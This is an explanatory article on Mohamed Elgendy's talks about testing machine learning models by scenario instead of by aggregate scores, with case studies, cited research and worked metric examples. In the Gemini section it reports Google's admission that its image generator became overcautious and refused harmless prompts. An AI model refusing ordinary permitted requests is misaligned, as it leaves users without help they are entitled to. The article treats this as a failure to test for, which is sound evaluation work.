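# Mohamed Elgendy's talks and interviews on testing machine learning models

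## Elgendy's career and the record of his talks

Mohamed Elgendy is an Egyptian-born engineer and author. In 2021 he co-founded Kolena, a San Francisco company that makes software for testing machine learning models. In talks, podcasts and written interviews since then, he has made much the same argument, that engineers tend to judge a model by one overall score, which hides the situations where the model fails. He says they would do better to test each situation separately, roughly as programmers test the parts of a program.

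### Scores for models, tests for programs

A machine learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. To build one that spots weapons in X-ray images, engineers collect images, have people label the weapons in them, and adjust the model until its answers match the labels. Because a model can do well on images it has already seen by memorising them, engineers hold back some labelled examples, called the test set. They run the finished model on these and report scores based on how its answers compare with the labels.

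In a hypothetical test set of 1,000 images of bags, 50 show a weapon. The model raises an alarm on 60 of the images, and 40 of those alarms are correct.

| | Weapon in the bag | No weapon in the bag |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 40 | 20 |
| No alarm | 10 | 930 |

Four common metrics follow from these counts:

- Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right: (40 + 930) / 1,000, or 97%.
- Precision is the share of alarms that are right: 40 / 60, or about 67%.
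- Recall is the share of weapons that the model finds: 40 / 50, or 80%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here about 73%. It sits nearer the lower of the two, so a model cannot earn a high F1 by doing well on only one of them.

Accuracy overstates how good a model is when the thing it looks for is rare. A model that never raised an alarm would score 95% on this test set and find no weapons, which is why precision and recall matter so much in a case like this one. But all four metrics are aggregates, each a single number computed over the whole test set. A recall of 80% doesn't show whether the ten weapons were missed at random or were all, say, knives lying edge-on to the scanner.

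Ordinary software has a different testing tradition. A programmer who writes a function to take 20% off a price can also write a unit test for it, a few lines that call the function with 100 and check that the answer is 80. The test covers one small piece of the program and either passes or fails. Large projects build up thousands of these tests, and programmers run them again after every change, a practice called regression testing. If a test that passed before the latest change now fails, the change has broken something that used to work (a regression), and the failed test shows where.

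Elgendy wants to apply both habits to machine learning, though he grants that they fit only loosely. In *What is AI Quality?* (2024), an MLOps Community podcast interview, he says that a software tester knows the logic of each function and can assert what it should do, whereas machine learning tests rely on datasets. Nobody can write down the right output for every possible X-ray image. One wrong answer is also not necessarily a defect, as a wrong price would be, because even a good model gets some images wrong. A unit test for a model therefore needs a group of examples and a pass mark, rather than the one input and one correct answer needed to test a function.

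### Career

The fullest account of Elgendy's career is Datacast's *Machine Learning Testing with Mohamed Elgendy*, an interview that the podcaster James Le recorded in March 2021 and wrote up as first-person highlights. Nearly all of it comes from Elgendy himself. Speaker biographies on conference sites agree with it, but speakers usually supply those themselves, so they add little independent support.

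He studied biomedical engineering at Cairo University in the early 2000s. He chose it over computer engineering because it was closer to applications, and he went into operating rooms with physicians to see where engineering might help them. After working in Egypt for about three years, he concluded that the region's medical equipment companies mostly sold and maintained equipment and built little of it. He moved to the United States, got an MBA and found software jobs that happened to be in the medical field. At night he wrote two books on business analysis, the work of finding out what customers need and turning it into written requirements for engineers. That background shows in his later talks, where he describes the scenarios in a test set as a reflection of a product's functional requirements.

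Elgendy moved into machine learning at Twilio, whose products let programmers add messaging and calls to their own software. The Org's career profile, *Mohamed Elgendy*, dates his time there to 2013–2015. He managed a team that built internal tools and then one that built tools for machine learning. He also worked on Twilio Understand, which detects sentiment in text and turns the text into structured data, but he found that language processing did not excite him.

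At Amazon, where Elgendy worked from 2015 to 2018 according to The Org, he managed engineers on the Kindle team. He pitched the company's leadership a computer vision "think tank", a small group of specialists who would move between departments to solve their problems. Engineers with the right skills were hard to hire, so he set up a three-month course through Amazon's internal machine learning university. He planned to train 25 to 30 of the company's engineers and recruit the best into a first team of four or five. Superb AI's *Machine Learning Testing with Mohamed Elgendy*, a page that carries the Datacast episode, credits him with founding and managing the group. Elgendy told Datacast that he does not much enjoy teaching for its own sake, but he valued having to give a class reasons for claims such as "architecture A is better than architecture B".

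His talks draw most clearly on his next job, as head of engineering at Synapse Technology Corporation from 2018 to 2020. Synapse made software that examined images from airport X-ray machines and drew boxes around prohibited items, from guns and knives to bottles and toothpaste. In a newsletter interview, Cerebral Valley's *Kolena aims to redefine quality standards in ML*, he says he built weapon detection for the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens American air passengers, and the Department of Defense. The airport systems had no internet connection, which made them awkward to install, maintain and upgrade. Synapse also had to increase production from one or two finished units a month to 20 or 30 a week without losing accuracy.

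Getting enough data was the other difficulty. Synapse began with six or seven X-ray machines in a warehouse, bought real knives and guns, and scanned them by hand to get a few thousand images. Once the first model was in use, the company stored what the machines scanned. Within six months it had millions of images, and by the time Elgendy left it had 25 million. An offshore team relabelled them repeatedly under his instruction, because the engineers learned more about the problem each time they worked on the model and changed how they wanted the images labelled. Palantir later bought Synapse, according to *Mohamed Elgendy*, a speaker biography from TWIML, a company that runs a podcast and a conference on machine learning.

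He has given slightly different accounts of how Kolena grew out of this. In 2021 he told Datacast that he began sketching a testing product on a whiteboard after the sale of Synapse, and put it aside when the pandemic began. He told Cerebral Valley that the three co-founders started thinking about a testing framework while he was writing a book. Silicon Republic's *Kolena*, a profile from September 2024, traces the company to an airport X-ray demonstration in which a model with 99% accuracy missed a gun. All three versions can be true. Datacast's written highlights do not include the demonstration, but they cover only part of a conversation of about an hour, so he may still have mentioned it.

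The book was *Deep Learning for Vision Systems*, which Manning published in November 2020. The publisher approached Elgendy in 2018, when he was considering a graduate degree in computer vision, and he chose to write the book as the more practical way to learn the subject. He spent two years writing it and six months editing it. His favourite chapter covers six convolutional neural networks, a type of model for recognising images, and explains how each improved on the one before, so that readers lose their fear of research papers.

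In 2020 he was vice-president of engineering for the AI platform at Rakuten, the Japanese internet and telecoms group. He describes the job as a chance to try his ideas about testing in a large company. His team built a platform from open-source components on top of Rakuten's own systems and tried several approaches to testing. This convinced him that good testing could cut experimentation time by half or more. He told Cerebral Valley that his work at Rakuten also went beyond images and text to time-series data, alarm detection and preventive maintenance.

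He left with his lead engineer, who had followed him from Synapse, to start Kolena in January 2021. The Org says he started his job there in May 2021, which may be the date of a formal appointment. He told MLOps Community that the name is Egyptian slang for "all of us". His two co-founders were Andrew Shi, the chief technology officer, and Gordon Hart, the chief product officer. Elgendy had counted more than 200 tools on the market for managing data, developing models and deploying them, but thought that hardly anyone made tools for the step between training a model and releasing it. Kolena had raised $21 million by September 2024, according to Silicon Republic. Of that, $15 million came from a September 2023 round led by the venture firm Lobby Capital.

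Elgendy therefore sells what he recommends, and anyone he persuades that a single score is not enough becomes a possible customer. Most of the figures he offers for the benefits of testing are about Kolena's existing customers or places where he ran engineering.

### The appearances

Elgendy's 2022 talks overlap heavily. Two of them are MLOps Community's *Build a Culture of ML Testing and Model Quality* (2022), number 76 in the podcast series Coffee Sessions, and TWIML's *Infrastructure for Rigorous ML Model Testing* (2022), a session at the online conference TWIMLcon. Their abstracts are almost word-for-word the same. Both say that global metrics such as accuracy and F1 give a "low-resolution picture" of a model, and both recommend unit and functional testing and tracking failures from one model version to the next. About two weeks after TWIMLcon, Elgendy spoke at the Computer Vision Summit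 in Boston. Van Buren's *Infrastructure for Rigorous ML Model Testing* (2023), a post on Kolena's website, introduced the recording of that talk under the title he had used at TWIMLcon. It is safer to count these three talks as one message repeated than as three separate statements. Kolena's webinar *Systematic Testing for Trustworthy AI* covers related topics and adds robustness, fairness and bias.

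By 2024 his subject had widened from testing to "AI quality" and industry standards. He gave an interview for Project Geospatial's *GEOINT 2024* (2024) at a trade event for geospatial intelligence. He also spoke to MLOps Community, to Eye on A.I. (2024), a podcast hosted by the former New York Times journalist Craig S. Smith, and to The Fabric for *Mohamed Elgendy, Co-Founder & CEO of Kolena* (2024). These three interviews came within five weeks of one another, shortly before the AI Quality Conference that Kolena was helping to organise for 25 June. The latest interview, Cerebral Valley's *Kolena Introduces AI-agents for Document Analysis and Understanding*, is mainly about a new product for analysing documents.

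Few of his hosts had reason to press him. MLOps Community was Kolena's partner in the June conference, and its presenter, Demetrios Brinkmann, introduces Elgendy as a close friend and urges listeners to attend. Brinkmann does question whether new standards would just add to the many that nobody uses, but he does not ask for evidence that the testing method works. Lobby Capital, which led Kolena's 2023 funding round, produces The Fabric. Cerebral Valley closes its interviews by inviting readers to propose founders and product launches for coverage. Kolena partnered with the AI Accelerator Institute for the Computer Vision Summits of 2023, the year after his Boston talk, and the webinar was Kolena's own production. Automotive IQ, a trade site, prints an article by him beside promotional copy for the company. TWIMLcon looks more independent, since Kolena is not on TWIML's 2022 sponsor list,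 and nothing ties Datacast or Eye on A.I. to the company commercially.

| Date | Appearance | Subject | Form in which it survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 (recorded) | Datacast, episode 70 | His career; the state of model testing; Kolena's beginnings | Audio, written highlights, timestamps |
| 25 January 2022 | MLOps Community, Coffee Sessions 76 | Limits of global metrics; unit tests for models | Audio (51 minutes), description |
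| 4–7 October 2022 | TWIML, session at TWIMLcon | Nearly the same abstract as Coffee Sessions 76 | Recording, abstract |
| 20 October 2022 | Computer Vision Summit, Boston, as posted by Van Buren | Test infrastructure; unit and regression tests | Video (20 minutes), short notice |
| Undated | Kolena, webinar | Managing model quality; robustness, fairness and bias | Video behind a sign-up form, list of subjects |
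| Undated, after September 2023 | Cerebral Valley, first interview | Why he founded Kolena; unit tests; customers | Full written interview |
| 2024, before 25 June | Project Geospatial, at GEOINT 2024 | Testing before deployment; the airport demonstration | Summary points |
| 3 May 2024 | MLOps Community, podcast | The meaning of AI quality; standards; test coverage | Transcript |
| 18 May 2024 | Eye on A.I. | Quality assurance; human and automated evaluation | Audio, description |
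| 4 June 2024 | The Fabric, episode 15 | His career decisions | Audio (62 minutes), description |
| September 2024 | Silicon Republic, company profile | Kolena's origin, funding and views on regulation | Article with quotations |
| Undated, after June 2024 | Cerebral Valley, second interview | A document-analysis product for business users | Full written interview |

Long passages in his own words are therefore in print from only a few occasions. The 2024 MLOps Community transcript is the most detailed and also the roughest. It renders Kolena as "Colonna" and "Polanda" in places, so an odd phrase may be the transcriber's and not his. The Cerebral Valley interviews read more smoothly. For Coffee Sessions 76, TWIMLcon and Eye on A.I., the written record is a paragraph or two of publicity, which gives his subject but not his arguments.

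None of the dated appearances is from 2025 or 2026. The AI User Conference's undated speaker page, *Mohammed Elgendy*, still lists him as the head of a testing and validation company, with session details to come "shortly".

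## Why models that score well fail in use

Elgendy argues against judging a model by a single score. He told Datacast in 2021 that no test set fully represents the real world. Engineers test on the images they managed to collect, but the mix is different when the model is in use, and they often don't know what mix they collected. In 2024 he described the usual practice to MLOps Community with a hypothetical model that scores 90% on a benchmark of a million examples. He called such a benchmark "just a bucket of data". The 90% doesn't show which situations the benchmark covered, or whether the model is really better than one that scores 85%.

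Averaging makes this worse. To get a model's overall accuracy, multiply its accuracy in each scenario by that scenario's share of the test set, and add up the results:

overall accuracy = (share of scenario 1 × accuracy in scenario 1) + (share of scenario 2 × accuracy in scenario 2) + …

Suppose a test set has 10,000 scans, and 100 of them show a gun lying alone in a bin. A model that gets all 100 of these wrong and the other 9,900 right still has an accuracy of 99%. A scenario that makes up 1% of the test set can never change the score by more than one percentage point.

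The formula also weights each kind of scan by its share of the test set, which may differ from its share of the customer's scans. If a fifth of the scans at a checkpoint showed lone guns, the same model would be right only 80% of the time there.

Even a careful breakdown of test results will not reveal a scenario that is missing from the test set. In *Beyond Aggregate Metrics* (2023), an Earley Information Science podcast transcript, Elgendy's co-founder Gordon Hart gives an example from their time at Synapse. The company had a filing cabinet of thousands of knives and thought it had covered the category well. But they were cheap knives, whose blades typically run only partway into the handle, and the models had come to rely on that feature. The team found out only in the field that the models did badly on knives with metal running the full length of the handle.

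Elgendy also complains that engineers can't tell from a score what to fix. They "shoot in the dark", he told Datacast, and may gather more data, build a more complex model or buy more powerful processors without knowing whether any of these will fix the fault. In the example above, an engineer who saw only the 99% score wouldn't know that all 100 errors were on scans of lone guns, and so wouldn't know to collect more of those scans.

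Choosing between two models is hard for the same reason. Elgendy told Cerebral Valley that a team could spend weeks on evaluation and still not know which model was better. He asked what 95% accuracy means for a weapon detector when objects overlap, or when lighting or weather changes (lighting and weather matter more for cameras than for X-ray machines).

### The gun in the empty bin

The lone gun comes from a story both founders tell about Synapse. In Hart's version, the company had installed its newest model at an American airport, and the security director began testing it with what he took to be the easiest case, a prop gun in the middle of an empty bin. The model missed the gun, even though the bin is almost transparent under X-ray and the image showed little else.

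The model could find small-calibre bullets scattered in a backpack among a laptop, a camera and chargers almost every time. Its recall for guns was 99.5% on a benchmark of hundreds of thousands of images, so it missed one gun in 200. Hart says people naturally assume the missed gun will be one of the hard ones. He traces the miss to an earlier fix that reduced false alarms in similar scenes but made the model worse at finding guns in empty bins. Nobody noticed because the team judged new models by high-level metrics over the whole benchmark.

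Elgendy's account in Silicon Republic involves a live demonstration of a model with 99% accuracy. Project Geospatial's summary of his 2024 interview describes it as a demo with the TSA. Elgendy adds, as Hart does not, that an earlier version with only 97.2% accuracy was better at spotting a gun in an empty bin, though it needed work on "less important scenarios". He says the lower-scoring model was therefore better for the customer, and that the team would have seen this "in minutes" had it tested at a finer grain.

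Hart's explanation would account for this, since a fix that reduced false alarms could have raised the newer model's score while introducing a new weakness. The counts below are invented, but they produce Elgendy's two totals.

| Images read correctly | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Gun alone in a bin (200 images) | 196 (98%) | 100 (50%) |
| All other images (9,800) | 9,524 (97.2%) | 9,800 (100%) |
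| Whole test set (10,000) | 9,720 (97.2%) | 9,900 (99%) |

The founders' figures don't contradict each other, because accuracy and recall measure different things and one model can have 99% accuracy and 99.5% recall. But they are hard to check. Neither founder names the airport, gives a date, or says how often the model missed guns in empty bins. That rate matters most, because a model with 99.5% recall whose errors fell at random would still occasionally miss an easy gun. One miss in front of a customer is therefore weak evidence of a blind spot. The only other evidence is the founders' statement that they investigated afterwards and found one.

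Hart gives another example from a pedestrian-warning system that Kolena evaluated. One model found people in each video frame, a second tracked them from frame to frame, and a third judged whether they were about to cross the road. A new version of the first model scored better on a large test set, partly because it was better at spotting people who were far away or at the edges of the picture. But with that version, the whole system did worse on pedestrians close to the car. The team found the problem by testing all three models together.

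### How teams were testing

By Elgendy's account, many teams worked the way Hart says Synapse did. In 2021, after talking with hundreds of practitioners, he told Datacast that teams fell into two groups. Some were content with the standard metrics, and nobody pushed their engineers to go further. Others split their test sets into small slices, each tied to a specific model behaviour. He expected the first group to feel the need for proper testing soon. He had counted about 200 tools and called testing "very under-served" among them. He thought the most viable effort to understand models in production was going into explainability, meaning methods that try to show why a model gave a particular answer.

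He put himself in the second group and said he had used slices at Amazon, Synapse and Rakuten. This is hard to reconcile with Hart's description of how Synapse approved its models. Perhaps Synapse started using slices after the missed gun.

Elgendy found the idea harder to sell than he expected. When Kolena offered prospective customers a rigorous testing platform, he told MLOps Community, they always answered "we have something". He accepted this, since nobody releases a product without any checks. But he also recalls customers saying that they had thought they were testing properly and were now having second thoughts. He says the first couple of weeks of customer conversations ended his worry that the lack of competitors meant the problem was unimportant or impossible to solve. This account is a founder's memory of sales calls, and people who agree to talk to a testing company are probably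 more worried about testing than most.

Generative AI, which produces text or images instead of choosing a label, drew more attention to evaluation. By 2024, Elgendy said, everybody was thinking about evaluating large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Kolena no longer had to persuade people that evaluation mattered, though he thought they still needed to learn how to do it.

Elgendy's *Letter From the CEO*, written after Kolena's 2023 funding round, applies the diagnosis to companies that build on or buy other people's models. Builders increasingly start from a foundation model, a large general-purpose model they adapt to their own product. He argues that they see little of its "guts" and lack the tools to test it well, so the product may behave unexpectedly. Sales staff then promise things the model cannot do. Buyers see an aggregate accuracy of 99% and assume it is good enough,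 but the task they need most could fall in the other 1%.

The point about buyers holds. It is the weighted average again, with the shares taken from the buyer's own workload. The point about builders is less convincing. A team can test a foundation model by sending it inputs and scoring the outputs, without seeing inside it. Kolena's own scenario tests work on outputs too. A builder in this position mainly needs a good collection of examples from its own users.

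### Google's eye screening in Thailand

Kolena's *How to Prevent Costly ML Model Failures Through Rigorous Testing*, an undated post by the company's editorial team rather than Elgendy, also describes a case documented by people outside the company. A Google Health model that checked photographs of the eye for signs of diabetic disease rejected more than 20% of the images in use because their quality was lower than in the lab. The post calls this a "very public and costly failure" and says that test cases for low-light and low-resolution images could have caught it.

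The field study behind the story is *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, by Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020). They observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics in Thailand, and found that clinics with limited resources struggled to produce images of the quality the system required. Kolena's source for the rejection rate is an MIT Technology Review article, *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020), which puts it at more than a fifth.

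The article also explains that the rate was so high because Google had designed the system to refuse images below a certain quality, to keep its answers accurate, and nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Patients whose images the system refused had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which frustrated nurses when they believed the patients' eyes were healthy. Slow internet connections caused further delays. One nurse said the clinic had screened only ten patients in the first two hours.

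The refusals were a different kind of failure from the missed gun, which was a wrong answer masked by a good average. The system declined to answer, as its designers intended, but they seem to have underestimated how often it would do so.

Kolena's description of a product handed to customers is also misleading. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) describes the fieldwork as part of a supervised study with consenting patients, and argues for doing such research before wide deployment. In response, the team had eye specialists review the unreadable images alongside the patients' records, so a rejected image no longer led automatically to a referral.

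The model remained accurate in Thai clinics. In *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022) report a trial at nine primary care sites, with 7,651 patients in the analysis. For sight-threatening disease, the model's accuracy was 94.7%, compared with 93.5% for the retina specialists who checked its work. It detected 91.4% of those cases, compared with 84.8% for the specialists. Raumviboonsuk and colleagues still concluded that anyone introducing such a model has to plan for the clinic's conditions and workflow.

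Scenario tests would not have caught the rejections if Google had run them on the data in *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019), an earlier validation on images from Thailand's national screening programme. The 25,326 images analysed were all "gradable", meaning good enough to assess, so the team would have learned little about photographs too poor to grade by splitting them into scenarios.

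A test case built from dim photographs taken in real clinics probably would have exposed the problem, as long as the testers counted rejected images as well as wrong answers. So Kolena's claim is plausible for the rejected images, but somebody would first have had to collect such photographs from the clinics. No set of images would have revealed the slow internet or the cost to a patient of another day off work.

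Chatbots show a similar gap between lab results and use. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* describes a study in which chatbots were 95% accurate at identifying medical conditions in the lab, but less than 35% accurate when people described similar problems in conversation. The lab test didn't involve users, which is a bigger omission than leaving out a rare type of case.

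### What research says about the causes

Independent research most clearly supports Elgendy's point about averaging. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues (2019) studied what happens when one label covers several visibly different conditions. "Lung cancer", for example, includes solid and partly solid tumours, both near the centre of the lung and near its edge. A model can do well on the label as a whole but badly on one of these groups. They found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets. This is strong support from researchers with no testing product to sell, though it comes only from medical images.

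The problem persists in 2026, and recent papers point to a difficulty with fixing it by slicing. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that the groups in which a medical model fails do not always match the information developers have, such as a patient's age or sex. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) makes a similar point about image traits that nobody recorded. Hart's advice to start with information a company already has, such as location, time of day and weather, is sensible and takes little effort, but following it would not have found the knives.

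Software can look for the weak groups instead, by clustering images that the model represents in similar ways. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found that simple methods of this kind can help. The chest X-ray paper warns, however, that training teaches a model to ignore irrelevant variation between images. The differences that explain a failure may therefore be missing from the model's representation.

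Google's records of failures in production point mostly to causes other than weak scenarios. In *How ML Breaks*, Papasian and Underwood (2020) reviewed a decade of outages in one of the company's largest and oldest machine learning pipelines, the chain of programs that gathers data, trains models and puts them into use. Most outages had little to do with machine learning as such and came more from the difficulty of running one job across many computers.

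Stanford CS 329S (2022), university course notes, reports that 60 of 96 failures had no direct link to machine learning. Typical causes were scheduler errors and programs that joined data from several sources incorrectly. McGlohon (2021), in slides for a conference on keeping large systems running, summarises the same review as finding that 30% of failures were inherent to machine learning and 40% to distributed systems. The two summaries don't quite agree, perhaps because they group the cases differently, but in both, machine learning accounts for a minority of failures.

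*When Good Models Go Bad*, a 2021 TWIMLcon talk based on about 100 incidents over ten years, focuses more narrowly on bad models that reached, or nearly reached, the system that answers users' requests. Some were incompatible with that system, and others had subtle losses of quality, the kind of failure Elgendy worries about. The incidents may overlap with those in the earlier review.

This evidence probably understates the problem Elgendy describes. Outages get recorded because something visibly stops, whereas a model that misreads one kind of scan keeps running. The Stanford notes likewise describe failures specific to machine learning as rarer but harder to detect and potentially more dangerous.

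The notes also describe a model that got worse over time. A company hired consultants to build a model that forecast demand for groceries, and was very happy with it at first. A year later the model was consistently ordering too much of some items and too little of others, and eventually its forecasts became so bad that the company could no longer use it. According to the notes, the failure was caused by changes that came after release, so the model might well have passed scenario tests before then.

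## How he would unit-test a model

Elgendy's solution is to divide the test set into test cases, each a group of examples representing one scenario, and to score each case separately. He described most of the method to MLOps Community and Cerebral Valley, and Gordon Hart added practical details when he spoke to Earley Information Science.

### Building and running the test cases

Before a project starts, Elgendy would have the team list what the product has to do and what could go wrong with it, because he has seen too many trial projects fail when nobody had decided which behaviours the model needed to show. A pedestrian detector, for example, has to find people near and far, facing any direction, through cameras of very different resolution. Each of these conditions could become a test case.

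Next, the team sorts its test data to match the list. To check for gender bias, Elgendy would group the data by gender. He might go further and compare models on male users from one region. The groups can overlap, since one photograph may be both dim and blurred.

Each case then needs a metric and an acceptable score. Hart says the metric should match how customers will judge the product. Synapse learned that airport screeners stopped trusting a system that raised too many false alarms for each item it found, so a model with higher recall could still be the worse choice. The acceptable score also depends on the product, and Elgendy wants whole industries to agree on these limits.

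The team can now compare a new model with the old one case by case. Suppose the team has 900 ordinary images and 100 occluded images, in which something partly hides the object.

| Images read correctly | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (900 images) | 810 (90%) | 855 (95%) |
| Occluded (100 images) | 80 (80%) | 50 (50%) |
| Whole test set (1,000) | 890 (89.0%) | 905 (90.5%) |

The new model gets 15 more images right overall, but it gets half the occluded images wrong, compared with a fifth for the old model. A team that looked only at the total would release the new model. If the model steers a tractor and the occluded images show people behind tall crops, the team should keep the old one.

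Elgendy would automate this comparison. Teams mark some cases as critical and run the tests through continuous integration, a system that reruns them whenever somebody changes the software. Engineers can then train several models and spend their time only on those that don't regress on any critical case.

When a model fails in use, the team turns the failure into a new test case. Hart suggests a few hundred to a few thousand images for each case, and about 500 for the gun in the empty bin. The case stays in the test suite, so if a later change brings the fault back, the team should see it before release. An engineer would still have to fix it, so Kolena's post on costly failures goes too far in saying that adding a case after a bug fix solves the problem "once and for all".

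Elgendy says customers' test suites start with 10 or 20 cases and grow to hundreds within a few months. He likes that people who don't build models can contribute, including product managers and even customers. He thinks this lets a company work systematically through its long tail of rare situations, whereas before, the list was usually in one data scientist's head.

Finally, he would test the whole product, including the programs that prepare the input and process the output, as well as each model in it. Tests of single models can miss problems in the product. In Hart's pedestrian-warning system, for example, a better detector made the warnings worse. Hart would still run most tests on single models, so that teams can work independently.

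Engineers at the speech-recognition company Deepgram describe a similar problem in SE Radio's *Jacob Visovatti and Conner Goodrum on Testing ML Models for Enterprise Products* (2025). A customer might search Deepgram's transcripts for product names. If Deepgram improves its transcription and the text changes enough, that search can stop working, even though Deepgram's own tests show progress.

### Gemini's pictures of people

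Elgendy's most detailed example is the image generator in Google's Gemini chatbot, which Google stopped from drawing people in February 2024, three weeks after launch. Google wanted the generator to avoid racial and gender bias, which Elgendy called a noble goal. He said the test for bias also needed negative examples, meaning prompts for which a diverse result would be wrong. A picture of the US founders, for example, has to show their actual ethnicity. A model that drew a mixed group of founders would pass a test of diversity alone.

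Elgendy would test diversity and factual accuracy together. Asked for another example, he imagined a chatbot on the gaming site Twitch that has to name a game's top four scorers, whatever their gender. He would usually let accuracy override other aims. The transcript is garbled here, but he seems to make an exception for private data, which a chatbot should withhold even when it is correct.

Google's explanation supports Elgendy on the main point. Raghavan (2024), then a senior vice-president, wrote in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that the company had tuned the generator to show a range of people and "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". He also wrote that the model had become much more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless prompts, a second cause that Elgendy doesn't mention. Elgendy's test would miss these refusals if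 it scored only finished pictures. The team would need to include harmless prompts and treat each refusal as a failure, just as a test of the Thai eye-screening system would have had to count rejected photographs.

It is less clear that a missing test was to blame. Elgendy says Google's test coverage did not include this scenario, but in the same answer he admits that he doesn't know how Google evaluated Gemini. Google may have tried such prompts and misjudged how much the results mattered. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised "robust evals and red-teaming" afterwards, according to Michigan Public (2024), which suggests that Google thought its testing had fallen short. (Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave.)

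The advice to test in both directions has held up well. The AI company Anthropic recommends it in *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026), a guide to "evals", or evaluations, as tests of language models are usually called. When its engineers added web search to the Claude chatbot, they tested questions that needed a search, such as the weather, and questions that did not, such as who founded Apple. A team that tested only the first kind could end up with a model that searches for almost everything. Anthropic says it took many rounds of changes to get the balance right.

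### The savings he reports

The description of Elgendy's 2022 episode for MLOps Community promises "great results" from unit and functional testing, without figures. He gives some elsewhere.

| Where | Gain Elgendy reports | What he leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Rakuten | More than 50% of experimentation time saved | How long experiments took before, and how the team measured the saving |
| Labelling in general | 90% of the effort saved | Which project or customer the figure comes from |
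| Rad AI, which makes software for radiologists | 70–80% fewer production failures within a few months; productivity up 10 to 15 times | The original failure rate, and what counted as a failure |
| Plus One Robotics | More than 20 models built and tested a week by one or two engineers | How many they managed before |

The Rakuten figure comes from his Datacast interview. He put it more loosely there, saying the team found it could save "up to more than 50%" if it did the testing right, which could describe the best case or a typical one.

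He told Cerebral Valley that Rad AI's result is like raising a model's accuracy from 99% to 99.7%. Removing 70% of that model's failures would cut its failure rate from 1% to 0.3%. The 99% is only an example, and he doesn't say where Rad AI started. The same 70% cut would take a model from 90% to 97%, which leaves ten times as many failures as in his example.

The 99.7% is itself an aggregate score, the kind of number he tells engineers to distrust. Rad AI was also moving from older language-processing methods to generative AI. Elgendy says the gains were similar after the change, but he gives no comparison that separates the effect of testing from that of better models.

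The reasoning behind the labelling claim is sensible, since a team that knows its model fails on lone guns can label more pictures of lone guns and skip the rest. Whether this saves 90% depends on how narrow the failures are and how easily the team can find the right pictures before anyone has labelled them. The test cases need labels too. The claim about Plus One Robotics is the easiest of the four to believe, because automation lets a small team run more tests, but the number of models tested is weak evidence of their quality.

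Kolena's post on costly failures gives an invented example, with five engineers and ten customers, in which poor testing costs $488,000 a year.

### Older versions of the idea

Elgendy told MLOps Community that when Kolena looked at who else was working on testing, "we were the first ones to start thinking about it". If he meant the method, this is wrong, because Google engineers had published most of it four years before he founded the company.

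In *The ML Test Score* (2017), Breck, Cai and colleagues list 28 tests and monitoring practices for machine learning systems. One is to check quality on every important "slice" of the data, and their example is very close to Elgendy's argument: overall accuracy rises by 1% while accuracy for one country drops by 50%. They suggest absolute limits for a slice, such as an error rate below 5%, and relative ones, such as a change of less than 1% from the previous release. They also recommend a test that runs the whole pipeline and an automatic system that can block a model before release. Elgendy had reason to think the industry needed persuading. When Breck and colleagues surveyed several dozen teams at Google, no test on the list was used by more than 80% of them.

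Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, brought unit testing to language software with a method called CheckList. The tester fills in a grid, with abilities such as handling negation down the side and three types of test across the top:

- A minimum functionality test is a set of simple examples with known answers. Ribeiro and colleagues took the idea from unit tests.
- An invariance test makes a change that shouldn't matter. If someone swaps the place name in a complaint about an airline, the software should still read it as a complaint.
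- A directional test makes a change with a predictable effect. Adding "You are lame" to a message should not make the software rate it as more positive.

The last two need no labels, because the tester only compares the model's answers before and after the change. This is an advantage over Elgendy's method as he describes it. The tests also revealed serious faults in commercial services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, which each failed on at least 90% of sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't".

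The evidence for CheckList is better than Kolena's customer stories. In a user study, people who had the method wrote twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as people without it. However, the study didn't measure whether this prevented failures in use.

Elgendy may have meant that Kolena was the first company to sell this kind of testing, a claim that is harder to check. Giskard, another testing startup, soon followed. Combessie (2021), in *How did the idea of Giskard emerge?*, credits the Google paper as one inspiration for it.

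Elgendy's use of "unit test" is also unusual. Eugene Yan's *Don't Mock Machine Learning Models In Unit Tests* (2024) uses the term for small, quick checks with a few examples written into the test itself. Such a test might check that a model's error falls during training, or that a score of 0.99 means "unsafe" and not "safe". Yan would leave larger data files to integration tests and evals, so he would call a test on Hart's 500 images of lone guns an eval. Kolena's *Unit Testing for Machine Learning* defines unit testing as scenario-level testing, then says it can reveal problems that "isolated unit tests" miss. A company needs both kinds of check. A programmer who hears that a model has unit tests may picture Yan's kind, which show that the code works but not how well the model handles occluded objects.

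### Missing scenarios and noisy scores

As with Synapse's knives, a scenario goes untested if nobody thinks of it. Ribeiro and colleagues found that writing tests from scratch takes a lot of creativity and often leaves gaps. Their software suggests words to fill in a template, but a person still chooses the template. The Deepgram engineers told SE Radio that audio quality, recording conditions, clip length and user settings combine in so many ways that designing a system to avoid every rare failure is almost impossible. Adding a test after each failure fills the gaps, but only after a customer has seen the model fail.

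Small test cases have another problem, which is chance. If a model gets a share *p* of *n* randomly chosen images right, the usual 95% margin of error is roughly:

1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

A score of 80% on 20 images is therefore uncertain by about 18 points either way. On 500 images, the margin is about 3.5 points. In the example with occluded images, the fall from 80% to 50% on 100 images is far too large to be luck. But the rise in the total from 89.0% to 90.5% might be luck, so the team might have released a worse model because of a chance rise in the total score.

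Tight limits need a lot of data. Measuring a 5% error rate to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 images, which are hard to collect for a scenario that matters because it is rare.

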